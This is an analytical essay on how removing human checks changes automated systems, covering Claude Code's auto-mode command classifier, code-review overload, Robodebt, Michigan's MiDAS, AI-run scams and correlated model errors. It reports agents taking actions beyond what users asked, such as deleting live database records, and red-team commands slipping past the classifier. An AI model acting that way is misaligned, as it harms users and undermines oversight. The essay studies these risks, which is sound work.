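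Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The announcement also gives the number of times testers and auto mode disagreed, which is enough to fill in a complete table of their decisions.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them. Using both checks would therefore have stopped only a few more commands than auto mode alone, at least with people this inattentive.

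Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Radar operators show a similar decline during a long watch, called the vigilance decrement. The testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest all along, which could explain some of the drop.

The result comes from the company that sells the product, and the testers had no stake in the code and could not have lost anyone's work by being careless. A programmer whose own database was at risk would probably catch more than 13.6% of such commands, and 76.6% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. How much more they catch in practice is unknown.

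People did far better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven actions. They spent 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action.

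The two tasks were very different. Yan's participants saw 18 prompts in ordinary language, such as a request to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, and more than a third of the prompts overreached. Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad shell command among many good ones, and people miss rare things more often. Some of Yan's participants may also have wanted the lounge pass. Even so, the result suggests that human approval can work reasonably well if the requests are few and easy to understand.

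Cutting the number of prompts was not enough by itself. In another of Yan's groups, a model allowed eight routine actions and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked only 53.9% of those seven and approved the rest.

Anthropic also examined sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used a model to grade how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had requested them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

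This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Auto mode was still optional, so its users may have been more experienced or had safer projects. The flagged sessions are also not a random sample, and the announcement doesn't say how often manual and auto sessions get flagged. If the safety systems flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto sessions, the flagged sessions with serious harm would number 0.63 per 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 per 1,000 auto sessions. Manual approval would then look slightly safer.

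Like moderation software, an automated check can repeat the same mistake many times. If 100 people encounter the same dangerous command and each has a 13.6% chance of noticing it, at least one will almost certainly stop and can warn the others. A classifier that misclassifies the command may let it through for all 100. But the company can correct the classifier for every user with one update, which isn't possible with tired people.

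Outside firms also tested the check by attacking it, and it performed well, though 11% of the planted commands got past it. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

I would read the evidence the same way if the testers had caught several times as many of the commands, because even testers who caught half would have missed far more than auto mode did. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary users' routine approvals were only a nominal review, but much weaker evidence about a careful engineer working on a critical system. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

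### The new default

On 14 August 2026, a week after the announcement, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users could switch back, and those who had already chosen another default kept it unless they agreed to change. The new default removed most of the prompts without any change in the law or in the number of people supervising agents. In October the company said it would also make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps.

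*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories that Anthropic published, reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, left an agent running at 10 pm. It worked until 5 am and had three pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) ready by morning.

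Customers still keep some prompts. The Nuro engineer goes back to manual approval when the agent comments on colleagues' code. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each action by hand when the agent is working on live systems.

Anthropic reports that, among business customers, users who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. That gain is useful but far smaller than the ninefold increase in uninterrupted work. The two figures cover different groups of users, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the prompts limited agents' running time much more than the amount of work finished.

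The 25% may also be too high. Microsoft engineers who adopted command-line agents then merged about 24% more pull requests, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026). Removing the prompts is unlikely to increase output as much as adopting the agent did. The people who chose auto mode early were probably keener users who would have increased their output anyway.

### More code than people can review

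Even when an agent can work all night, someone has to read what it wrote. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows developers' estimated output after adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work alone, as a multiple of what they would otherwise have produced.

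| Output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the human work that remains, such as reviewing pull requests and preparing releases. In their model, AI output is such a poor substitute for this work that even unlimited free code would increase releases by only a finite amount.

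However, review can't explain the whole pattern. Most of the fall, from 17.3 to 2.5, comes before a reviewer sees anything, and may only mean that agents write verbose code. Weak demand could also be holding back releases. New apps have become more common in most of the marketplaces the economists studied, but total use of new apps hasn't increased.

Data from inside firms show the strain on reviewers more directly. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a study of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton. Review time rose 49% at firms that used coding agents, while the volume of code rose by up to 30%, according to Cross (2026) in *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents*. When code queues for busy reviewers, one would expect delays to grow faster than the workload. Formal requests for changes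 also nearly doubled from a baseline of 13%, so many reviewers were evidently still reading the code and finding problems.

*What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites figures from Meta showing that, over a year, each change a person submits has grown by 106% in lines of code and the number of changes per developer has risen 51%. Together, these increases mean about three times as much code per developer. Houck adds that reviewers now get to a smaller share of changes within 24 hours, and that some large groups have thousands waiting. According to earlier research cited by Houck, developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review. If 7% had once been enough, reading three times as much code at the same speed would take more than 20% of their time.

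Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineers' work, found a much larger rise. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports the company's finding that median review duration rose 441.5% as teams moved from low to high use of AI, although average review time only about doubled. The estimates differ too much to give a reliable size for the slowdown, but they all show one.

Projects that rely on volunteers can't hire more reviewers to keep up with pull requests. Lamb (2026) reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that Apache DataFusion, a free database tool, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The number of first-time contributors each month more than tripled between June and October, and one account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours.

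Lamb used to review every contribution carefully, because preparing a pull request took work and showed that the contributor cared about the project. With an agent, a contributor's work can shrink to writing a short prompt, while the reviewer's work stays the same. The effort of writing code had protected reviewers' time, though nobody had planned it that way. Lamb now tries to put as much effort into a review as the author seems to have put into the pull request.

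Companies had a similar filter. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), Harjot Gill, who runs the code review company CodeRabbit, says managers used to choose carefully what to build "because engineering time was expensive". Now, he says, anyone can turn an idea into code, and review is the only filter left. Gill sells a product for this problem, but Lamb, who doesn't, saw much the same change.

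Developers can also use AI to help review the code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, in which those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up. The tools may still help, since people with the longest backlogs may be the most likely to try them. Developers thought AI review helped more when managers gave them time for reviews, code authors checked their own work first and reviewers concentrated on what mattered most.

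Approval fatigue can also return at this stage. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, has heard from developers that some colleagues approve a change if the AI reviewer has no real comments, and that those who still read everything feel overloaded. These are anecdotes, but Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that pull requests written partly by AI got fewer comments and were merged into the shared code faster than those written by people alone.

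Kerner reports that in a CodeRabbit-sponsored survey of 377 engineers and managers, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Some 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote. Only 14% said their organisations consistently applied clear standards for reviewing AI-written code.

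## What is lost and gained when people are removed

The effort of writing code used to screen out careless contributors, and hardly anyone noticed until AI agents made that effort unnecessary. Costly labour has had similar side effects elsewhere. Staff who can't handle every case pick the strongest ones, and some staff object to their instructions. Different people also make different mistakes, and they work slowly enough for courts and volunteers to keep up. An employer who replaces them with software saves on wages but may lose all of this.

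### Robodebt

Australian law bases a person's social security benefit on what they earn in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, looked for overpayments by comparing the income people had reported with what their employers had told the tax office. Before 2015, when the two didn't match, a compliance officer checked the file, asked the recipient about the difference and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to give details of each payment. The department decided whether to demand money back only after these checks.

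Officers reviewed about 20,000 cases a year, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry (overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). They chose the cases with the largest discrepancies and left most of the others alone. In November 2014, an official wrote that the latest comparison had flagged 260,000 people but staff could review only about 30,000. The plan that became Robodebt was meant to deal with work that "currently exceeds our capacity to undertake", according to a draft quoted in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

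The pool held 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, and officials assumed that so many meant a large sum had been overpaid. The Royal Commission pointed out that a mismatch isn't necessarily an overpayment. It also thought officers had probably found most of the overpaid money already, because they had started with the strongest cases.

To get through the remaining cases, the department dropped the officer's check. Robodebt's software divided the income an employer had reported evenly across the fortnights of the reported period, which was often the whole year. Suppose someone was out of work for 13 fortnights and then earned A$2,000 in each of the next 13. The software would spread the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights and count A$1,000 as undeclared income in each fortnight on benefits, even though the person had reported everything correctly. In 2014, staff tried averaging on one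 year's cases, and 94% came out as debts.

Recipients could correct the figures online, but they now had to prove what they had earned, sometimes up to five years earlier, though the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would use the website. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so averaging could be expected to decide most cases by default. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system.

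That system had started with about 1,000 people. In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 letters a week, up from 20,000 cases a year. This is about a fiftyfold increase, though it compares letters with completed reviews, and not every letter led to a debt.

Averaging was also unlawful as a way of proving a debt. Lawyers and policy staff at a second department, Social Services, had warned in 2014 that it didn't fit the law, but the proposal sent to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that one official had intentionally misled Social Services while the departments prepared the proposal, and that another had misled the ombudsman in 2017.

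The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence. In 2020 it agreed to repay A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel A$1.751 billion in debts. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that people received about A$112 million in compensation in 2022, and that a court approved another A$475 million in June 2026. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The government had promised that the budget package containing Robodebt would save A$1.7 billion. The Royal Commission also found that the debts had led some people to suicide.

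Removing the officers doesn't explain all of this, because averaging would have been unlawful however many cases it was used in. But an officer who phoned the person in the example would have heard about the 13 fortnights without work. The department had used averaging before, in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. A lawful automated check would have required employers to report each payment when they made it, which Australia has since made compulsory.

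### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency laid off 400 people, a third of its workforce, about a year before it installed a $47 million computer system called MiDAS in 2013, according to Bridge Michigan. MiDAS looked for fraudulent benefit claims, and it could find claimants guilty and penalize them without anyone reading the case. The agency made nearly 27,000 fraud findings in 2014, about twice as many as in 2012, according to News Sniffer's *Inside Michigan's faulty unemployment system that hit thousands with fraud*.

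The usually quoted error rate of 93% comes from an early review of some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that, in the full review, the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that it had passed to an investigator.

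In most of the reversed fraud cases, the person had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat, so these figures don't show how many people owed nothing. The difference between an honest overpayment and fraud mattered because fraud carried heavy penalties. The agency's penalty fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

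Investigators may have halved the error rate, or the computer may have sent them stronger cases. Either way, 44% is a very high error rate for a process that includes a person. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the main reason. Partway through the review, 72% of the reversals in cases with some staff involvement were cases where the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter. This was much the same mistake as Australia's, and neither people nor software caught it, because an investigator who has to follow a bad rule can't offer much protection against it.

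### Why scammers used to want sceptics to leave

Criminals also choose their cases when each one takes time. Some scammers send emails in which they claim to be Nigerian officials and offer a share of a fortune in return for a fee. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) argues that using such a well-known story is sensible. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but someone has to correspond with everyone who replies, and most people would become suspicious before they paid. An absurd story puts those people off before they reply.

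In a simplified version of Herley's model, the scammer gains *G* from each victim and loses *C* on each person who replies but never pays:

profit = victims × *G* − other replies × *C*

Suppose a scammer gains $2,000 from each victim, and each correspondence that comes to nothing costs $50 in labour. The table uses invented numbers to compare a plausible email with an absurd one.

| Email | Replies | Victims | Profit if a wasted reply costs $50 | Profit if it costs 50 cents |
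|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 1,000 | 20 | −$9,000 | $39,510 |
| Absurd | 100 | 15 | $25,750 | about $29,960 |

The plausible email attracts more victims but loses money when people answer the replies. If software answers them for 50 cents, the plausible email becomes the better choice. The scammer then no longer has a reason to avoid sceptical people, who were fairly safe as long as it took a person to deceive them.

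Herley's explanation may be wrong about Nigerian scam emails. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley's paper has no data on which emails succeed. Beginners may be copying a familiar format and mostly failing. Even so, Herley's arithmetic applies to any fraud that needs a long conversation.

Evidence from 2025 suggests that software can now hold the conversations used in romance scams, in which a scammer befriends someone online for weeks before asking for money. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gilad Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in these scams and concluded that 87% of the labour was structured conversation that a language model could take over. In a week-long blind test with 22 volunteers, people went along with the software's requests 46% of the time, compared with 18% for a human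 operator. The sample is small, but the software costs so much less that it would be worth using even if it did no better than people.

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, reported in early 2026 that scams whose operators paid sellers of AI tools took in an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for other scams. Big gangs are probably more likely to buy the tools, so AI may account for only part of the difference. No study yet shows whether scammers have begun to pursue the sceptics they used to avoid.

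Automated conversation can also be used against scammers. In 2024 the British phone company O2 introduced Daisy, an AI "grandmother" who chats to phone scammers to waste their time. In Herley's terms, Daisy adds replies that lead to no payment and makes each one take longer. This hurts a gang only as long as it relies on people to do the talking.

### Staff who object

A gang that employs hundreds of people has to worry that one of them will talk to the police, and a government that wants to break the law has the same problem. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that needing other people's help has been an important check on power. Soldiers and officials can refuse to help someone seize control of a country, but a leader with capable enough AI systems would no longer need them.

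Refusal seems to have mattered in some cases. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, which had assembled police, soldiers and armed factory militias. Some militiamen refused to turn up, and local leaders held back the rest of the forces. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

Refusal usually reduces an operation only in proportion to the number of people who refuse, but a leak takes only one person. If 5% of 1,000 officers won't carry out an order, the other 950 can still do most of the work. If each of the 1,000 has an independent 1% chance of telling a journalist, somebody almost certainly will. With ten officers, the chance that anyone does is less than 10%. The public knows about the alleged 20-second target checks in Gaza because six officers talked.

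Robodebt shows how weak this protection can be. In early 2016 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, wrote that staff were "being asked to commit a fraudulent act" (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). A year later Taylor warned the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, that others were misleading her about the scheme. The Canberra Times reports that nobody listened, and that Taylor resigned in July 2017. Taylor first objected while officers still handled the debts. After the online system opened to everyone in September 2016, it could raise a debt without involving an officer who might refuse.

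Most of the people with doubts did less than Taylor. Two officials at Social Services told the anti-corruption commission that they had thought the original proposal laughable, or so bad that it made them want to swear, but neither told the other department. Johnson (2023), in *Lawyers scared of department boss, Robodebt royal commission told*, reports evidence that lawyers, afraid of Campbell, spent months withholding advice that the scheme was unlawful. Fear also makes the calculation about leaks unreliable, because it can silence everyone at once.

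This fits older research on obedience. In an experiment Stanley Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 volunteers gave a stranger what they believed were the strongest electric shocks available, because an experimenter told them to continue.

Officials can also block orders they ought to carry out. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples after the Supreme Court ruled that they could marry. An elected government can't function if its staff ignore every lawful policy they dislike. The Royal Commission recommended the milder remedy of giving frontline staff better ways to report problems and requiring managers to respond.

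Developers can train AI models to refuse requests too, and most models already refuse some. However, copies of one model tend to refuse the same things, so a thousand copies provide much less independent judgment than a thousand people would. Whoever controls the training decides what all the copies refuse.

### When every reviewer makes the same mistake

Copies of a model also share its mistakes, so a second opinion from a copy is less useful. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims, gets 5% of them wrong, and all 500 people with a wrong decision appeal. If the second reviewer also errs 5% of the time, but independently of the first, the appeals correct 475 mistakes and leave 25. If a copy of the first model reviews the same files, it may leave nearly all 500. A different model that shares 60% of the first one's mistakes would leave 300.

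Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often chose the same answer when both were wrong. A model from Google and one from the company Writer had no publicly known connection, yet they agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also made more similar errors.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined how 37 models answered more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Every model got the same 160 questions wrong. Each of those questions had nine wrong answers, so if the models had chosen among these at random, the most popular one would have attracted about 23% of them. On one question all 37 models gave the same wrong answer, and on another six, 36 of them did. The answer key may be wrong in some of these cases, since 37 models that agree may well be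 right. Current models are far better than those of 2024, but if more accurate models share more of their errors, progress alone won't make their errors independent.

A panel of models can therefore be much smaller than it looks. *Nine judges, two effective votes* is the title of a paper cited in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026). The standard formula for the effective number of votes among *n* judges, when each pair's errors have a correlation of *r*, is

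effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

A correlation of 0.44 reduces a panel of nine judges to two effective votes. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would give fewer than three.

Human reviewers aren't fully independent either. Michigan's investigators shared a faulty rule, and the British camera operators whom Norris and Armstrong observed had similar prejudices about who looked suspicious. A large staff is most useful as a safeguard when its members can find things out for themselves, as Australia's compliance officers did when they phoned people. A model that reads only the existing file can't do this, however accurate it is.

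### Appeals and bug reports

Even a reviewer who would spot a mistake needs time to look at the case. Michigan's administrative courts once had a backlog of 23,000 unemployment appeals, according to News Sniffer's archived article. The appeals were worth hearing, since judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions in the cases that reached them in the year to September 2016.

In Australia, only about 5 in 10,000 of the unlawful debts reached the review system, according to the University of Sydney (2023). The debt notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the debt, so people had little idea what to challenge. When the tribunal overturned a debt because the department had averaged the person's income, the department corrected that case but kept averaging everyone else's. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore. A low number of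 appeals may therefore mean only that people can't work out how to appeal.

Software maintainers have less freedom than courts to let a backlog grow, because a report of a security flaw may describe something that criminals could exploit today, so somebody has to read it promptly. This became a problem for curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on a vast number of devices. Its small security team paid rewards for reports of real flaws. As with code contributions, the effort of writing a report had kept the number down until language models made reports easier to write.

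In January 2026 the team received seven reports within 16 hours, and had 20 for the year so far, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, had written in 2025 that each report occupied three or four people for half an hour or more. At that rate, seven reports take at least ten hours of the team's time. This verification cost, the effort of finding out whether a piece of machine work is correct and acceptable, didn't fall when reports became easier to write.

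LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that Stenberg tried several defences before ending the rewards that month. A form that asked whether the reporter had used AI worked for three or four reports, until people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts the next day, though public shaming helped a little.

The same tools have also made curl safer. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg knows of over a hundred useful reports from people using AI, and that these led to fixes. As models improve, a larger share of reports should be genuine, and the project's users will benefit. The team may still be short of time, though, because it has to confirm each genuine report and fix the bug, which takes more work than closing a false one.

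### Clearing records in Michigan

Limited staff time can also keep people from things they are entitled to. Michigan has long let people apply to have certain old convictions set aside, which makes it easier to find work. The legal scholars J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr studied the state's records and found in 2020 that only 6.5% of people had done so within five years of becoming eligible. Applicants had to learn that the option existed, fill in forms and go before a judge.

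In April 2023 Michigan began to clear many of these convictions automatically. More than a million people stood to benefit, too many for the courts to hear an application from each. Like MiDAS, the system handles cases that nobody had time to pursue, but it does so in favour of the people concerned. Anyone it wrongly overlooks can still apply to a court.

### Fewer readings and more cancers found

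Breast screening provides the best evidence that less human attention can give a better result. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this method or to one supported by AI. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* adds that the radiologists could also use the software's findings to help them decide.

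Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with the software and 73.8% without it. The rest were found between screenings. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared, so false alarms were no more common with the software. Earlier results from the trial, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, showed 44% less reading work with the software, and 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 without it.

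The reduction in work follows almost directly from the rule. If a tenth of examinations score 10, then for every 1,000 women screened, 900 examinations are read once and 100 are read twice. That makes 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, or 45% fewer.

Finding more cancers helps only if some of them would otherwise have done harm. Most of the additional cancers were small, invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that treating them early was worthwhile. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with the software, but that difference was not statistically significant, and the trial has not shown that fewer women died.

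The screening programme could safely use less human attention because every mammogram had previously been read twice, and a radiologist still looked at each one. Robodebt, by contrast, removed the only check that most cases would have had.

The score also directed second readings to the examinations most likely to show cancer. In Norwegian data, the version of the software used in the trial gave 87.1% of the cancers found by screening a score of 10. If the same was true in Sweden, about one in 18 of the examinations read by two people contained a detected cancer, compared with one in 156 overall. People are better at spotting things that appear more often, so sorting the examinations may have helped the radiologists find cancers as well as saving them time. But only about one in 1,100 of the examinations read by one person would have contained a detected cancer, and a reader who sees so few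 may become less alert.

Doctors who screen for cancer also find out when they were wrong, because a biopsy can settle most alarms and many missed cancers cause symptoms within a few years. Researchers could therefore count both false alarms and missed cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when they checked the screening trial's safety after the first 80,033 women, detection had not fallen and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. By contrast, the Australian department responsible for Robodebt launched it nationally without properly evaluating its pilot.

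An AI system that works well in one setting may not work as well in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 mammograms from five screening services in Britain's National Health Service. In a simulation where the system replaced the second reader, reading time fell by 32% and detection rose by 17.7%. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the old that the system needed a new threshold for flagging a mammogram.

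## Was attention the real limit, and does its cost disappear?

In the Swedish trial, radiologists did less reading and the software also helped them find more cancers. When both change at once, it is hard to tell whether human time or the quality of the machine had been limiting how widely a system was used. If human attention was the limit, as the thesis holds, cutting the human time per action should raise the number of actions even where the machine is no better.

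Human attention was a real limit in content moderation. In spring 2020, YouTube doubled its removals by letting software remove content without human review. Instagram still needed people to judge posts about suicide, and it acted on far fewer of those posts than before.

The evidence from military systems is less certain. The US Air Force cut some drone flights short for lack of crews, but it never found a way to fly the same aircraft with far fewer people, so this case didn't test the prediction. Target selection in Gaza seems to fit the prediction, since very short checks of an error-prone list reportedly let officers approve far more strikes, but commanders had also just loosened the rules on whom they could bomb.

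The evidence from surveillance is also mixed. Newark added cameras but no more people to watch them, and detected fewer incidents, so a lack of cameras was not the problem, though slow patrol cars also held the system back. Police requests for phone location data rose more than tenfold in two years, but this was a new tool rather than an existing one that had come to need fewer people.

The evidence from software agents only partly supports the idea that attention was the real limit, because removing Claude Code's approval prompts lengthened its uninterrupted runs far more than it increased the amount of finished work.

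Outside these four fields, Robodebt passes the test as clearly as YouTube does, because the Australian department replaced an officer's check with a worse method and then pursued far more people.

None of this rules out the rival explanations. YouTube could have stopped waiting for its reviewers in 2019 but chose not to, and after it did stop, it began bringing them back within months.

### Attention cost as a symptom

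Perhaps owners hired people only because the machines made mistakes, and the cost of attention would then be a result of unreliability. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, comes close to this view. It argues that safety is a major reason why AI spreads slowly in work where mistakes do serious harm. One of its examples is a tool from the hospital software company Epic that was meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but missed two thirds of cases in use.

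Scientists' use of AI also fits. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) examined 207,000 research sessions. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists used Claude most where it already performed well, and less on the problems they considered hardest.

A small calculation shows how unreliability and attention cost interact. Suppose an action earns its owner 30 cents. The machine gets one action in 100 wrong, each mistake costs the owner $50, and a check that catches every mistake costs 40 cents. The owner loses an average of 20 cents per action without checks and 10 cents with them, so the system stays switched off. Any one of these changes would make it profitable:

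- The machine makes half as many mistakes, so the owner earns 5 cents per unchecked action.
- A check costs 20 cents, so the owner earns 10 cents per checked action.
- Other people bear four fifths of the damage, so the owner earns 20 cents per unchecked action.

All three factors set the limit together. It makes sense to single one out only when there is evidence of which one changed.

Owners who suffer consequences when their systems make mistakes have mostly kept people involved. YouTube depends on the people who make its videos, and Waymo would be held responsible for a crash. The Australian department behind Robodebt faced very few consequences for its mistakes at first, and it dropped the officer's check without waiting for a better method. The symptom view therefore explains YouTube and Waymo well, but not Robodebt.

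### Fitting costs and slow organisations

Another possible limit is the cost of fitting a system to each task. In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg, Thompson and colleagues estimated the cost of building computer vision systems for visual tasks. They found that only 23% of the wages firms paid for such tasks went to those that were profitable to automate at the time. A bakery with five bakers, for example, might spend $14,000 a year on having them inspect food by eye, much less than a custom system would cost.

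*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) measures this difficulty for more than 420 job tasks. One task may need 20 judgements with two possible answers each. Another may need only one judgement with 500 possible answers, such as identifying an animal's species for a zoologist.

The bakery wouldn't buy the system even if nobody had to check its output, so attention is not the limit there. But an owner pays to fit a system only once per task, and pays for attention every time the system acts. YouTube can spread the fitting cost over all the videos people upload, so it adds very little per video. Language models have also reduced this cost, because an owner can often describe a task in words instead of training a new system. Fitting costs are a better explanation for why small firms automated so little than for why the largest firms employed so many people.

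In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They think the pace of that transformation depends mostly on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, while clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues think many people stop the analysis there, and that the next step is to ask how drug testing could become faster.

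On this view, removing human checks should produce much more activity than results. Software fits this prediction well, since AI tools increased the amount of code far more than the number of releases. The strike on the school in Minab also fits, since an analyst's correction never reached the target database.

Slow organisations can't explain the jumps at YouTube and in Australia, because in both cases the owner controlled the whole process and could remove the check with a single decision. Attention seems to have limited how much these systems did, while organisations had more influence over how much of that work was useful.

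### A model of two costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu, three business-school researchers, have built a model of the whole economy around the shortage of people to check machines. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a working paper, start by giving every task two costs. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work.) In simplified form, the costs are

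cost to automate = difficulty of the task / computing power

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience

Computing power grows quickly, so the cost to automate falls quickly. The cost to verify changes slowly because experts need years to gain experience. The feedback delay, which is the time a mistake takes to show, ranges from milliseconds for a programming error to years for an investment in a start-up. This waiting time counts as a cost in the model, even if the expert is doing something else, because whoever approved the work remains responsible for it.

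A firm automates a task if automation costs less than paying a worker to do it, and has a person check the result if checking costs less than the firm's budget for it. These two conditions sort tasks into four groups. The table uses invented numbers for a firm that would pay a worker $60 for each task and will spend up to $20 on checking it.

| Task | Cost to automate | Cost to verify | Group in the model |
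|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug that existing tests cover | $2 | $5 | Safe Industrial Zone |
| Write a five-year sales plan | $5 | $500 | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Mend a leaking pipe | $400 | $5 | Human Artisan Zone |
| End a feud between two departments | $300 | $200 | Pure Tacit Zone |

The sales plan is the worrying case because the firm saves $55 by letting a machine write it but can't afford to check whether it is good. Suppose the machine's plan has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that a person would have avoided and that would do $1,000 of damage. The average damage is $100, so automation loses $45 overall. But if the firm bears only 40% of the damage and its customers and suppliers bear the rest, it expects to lose $40 and still comes out $15 ahead, so it will use the unchecked plan. Catalini and colleagues call the harm from such work a "Trojan Horse" externality, and argue that legal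 liability would make firms willing to spend more on checking.

Suppose machines can cheaply do 40% of all tasks, people can check 50%, and whether a machine can do a task is unrelated to whether people can check it. Then 20% of tasks are in the safe zone and 20% in the risk zone. If computing power doubles, machines can do 80% of tasks, and each zone grows to 40%. Unchecked work has doubled even though checking is no harder than before.

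The paper's main measure is the "measurability gap", the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. In this example it rises from −10 to +30 percentage points. The gap starts below zero even though a fifth of tasks are already in the risk zone, because it subtracts tasks that people can check but machines can't do. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the size of the risk zone drives the danger.

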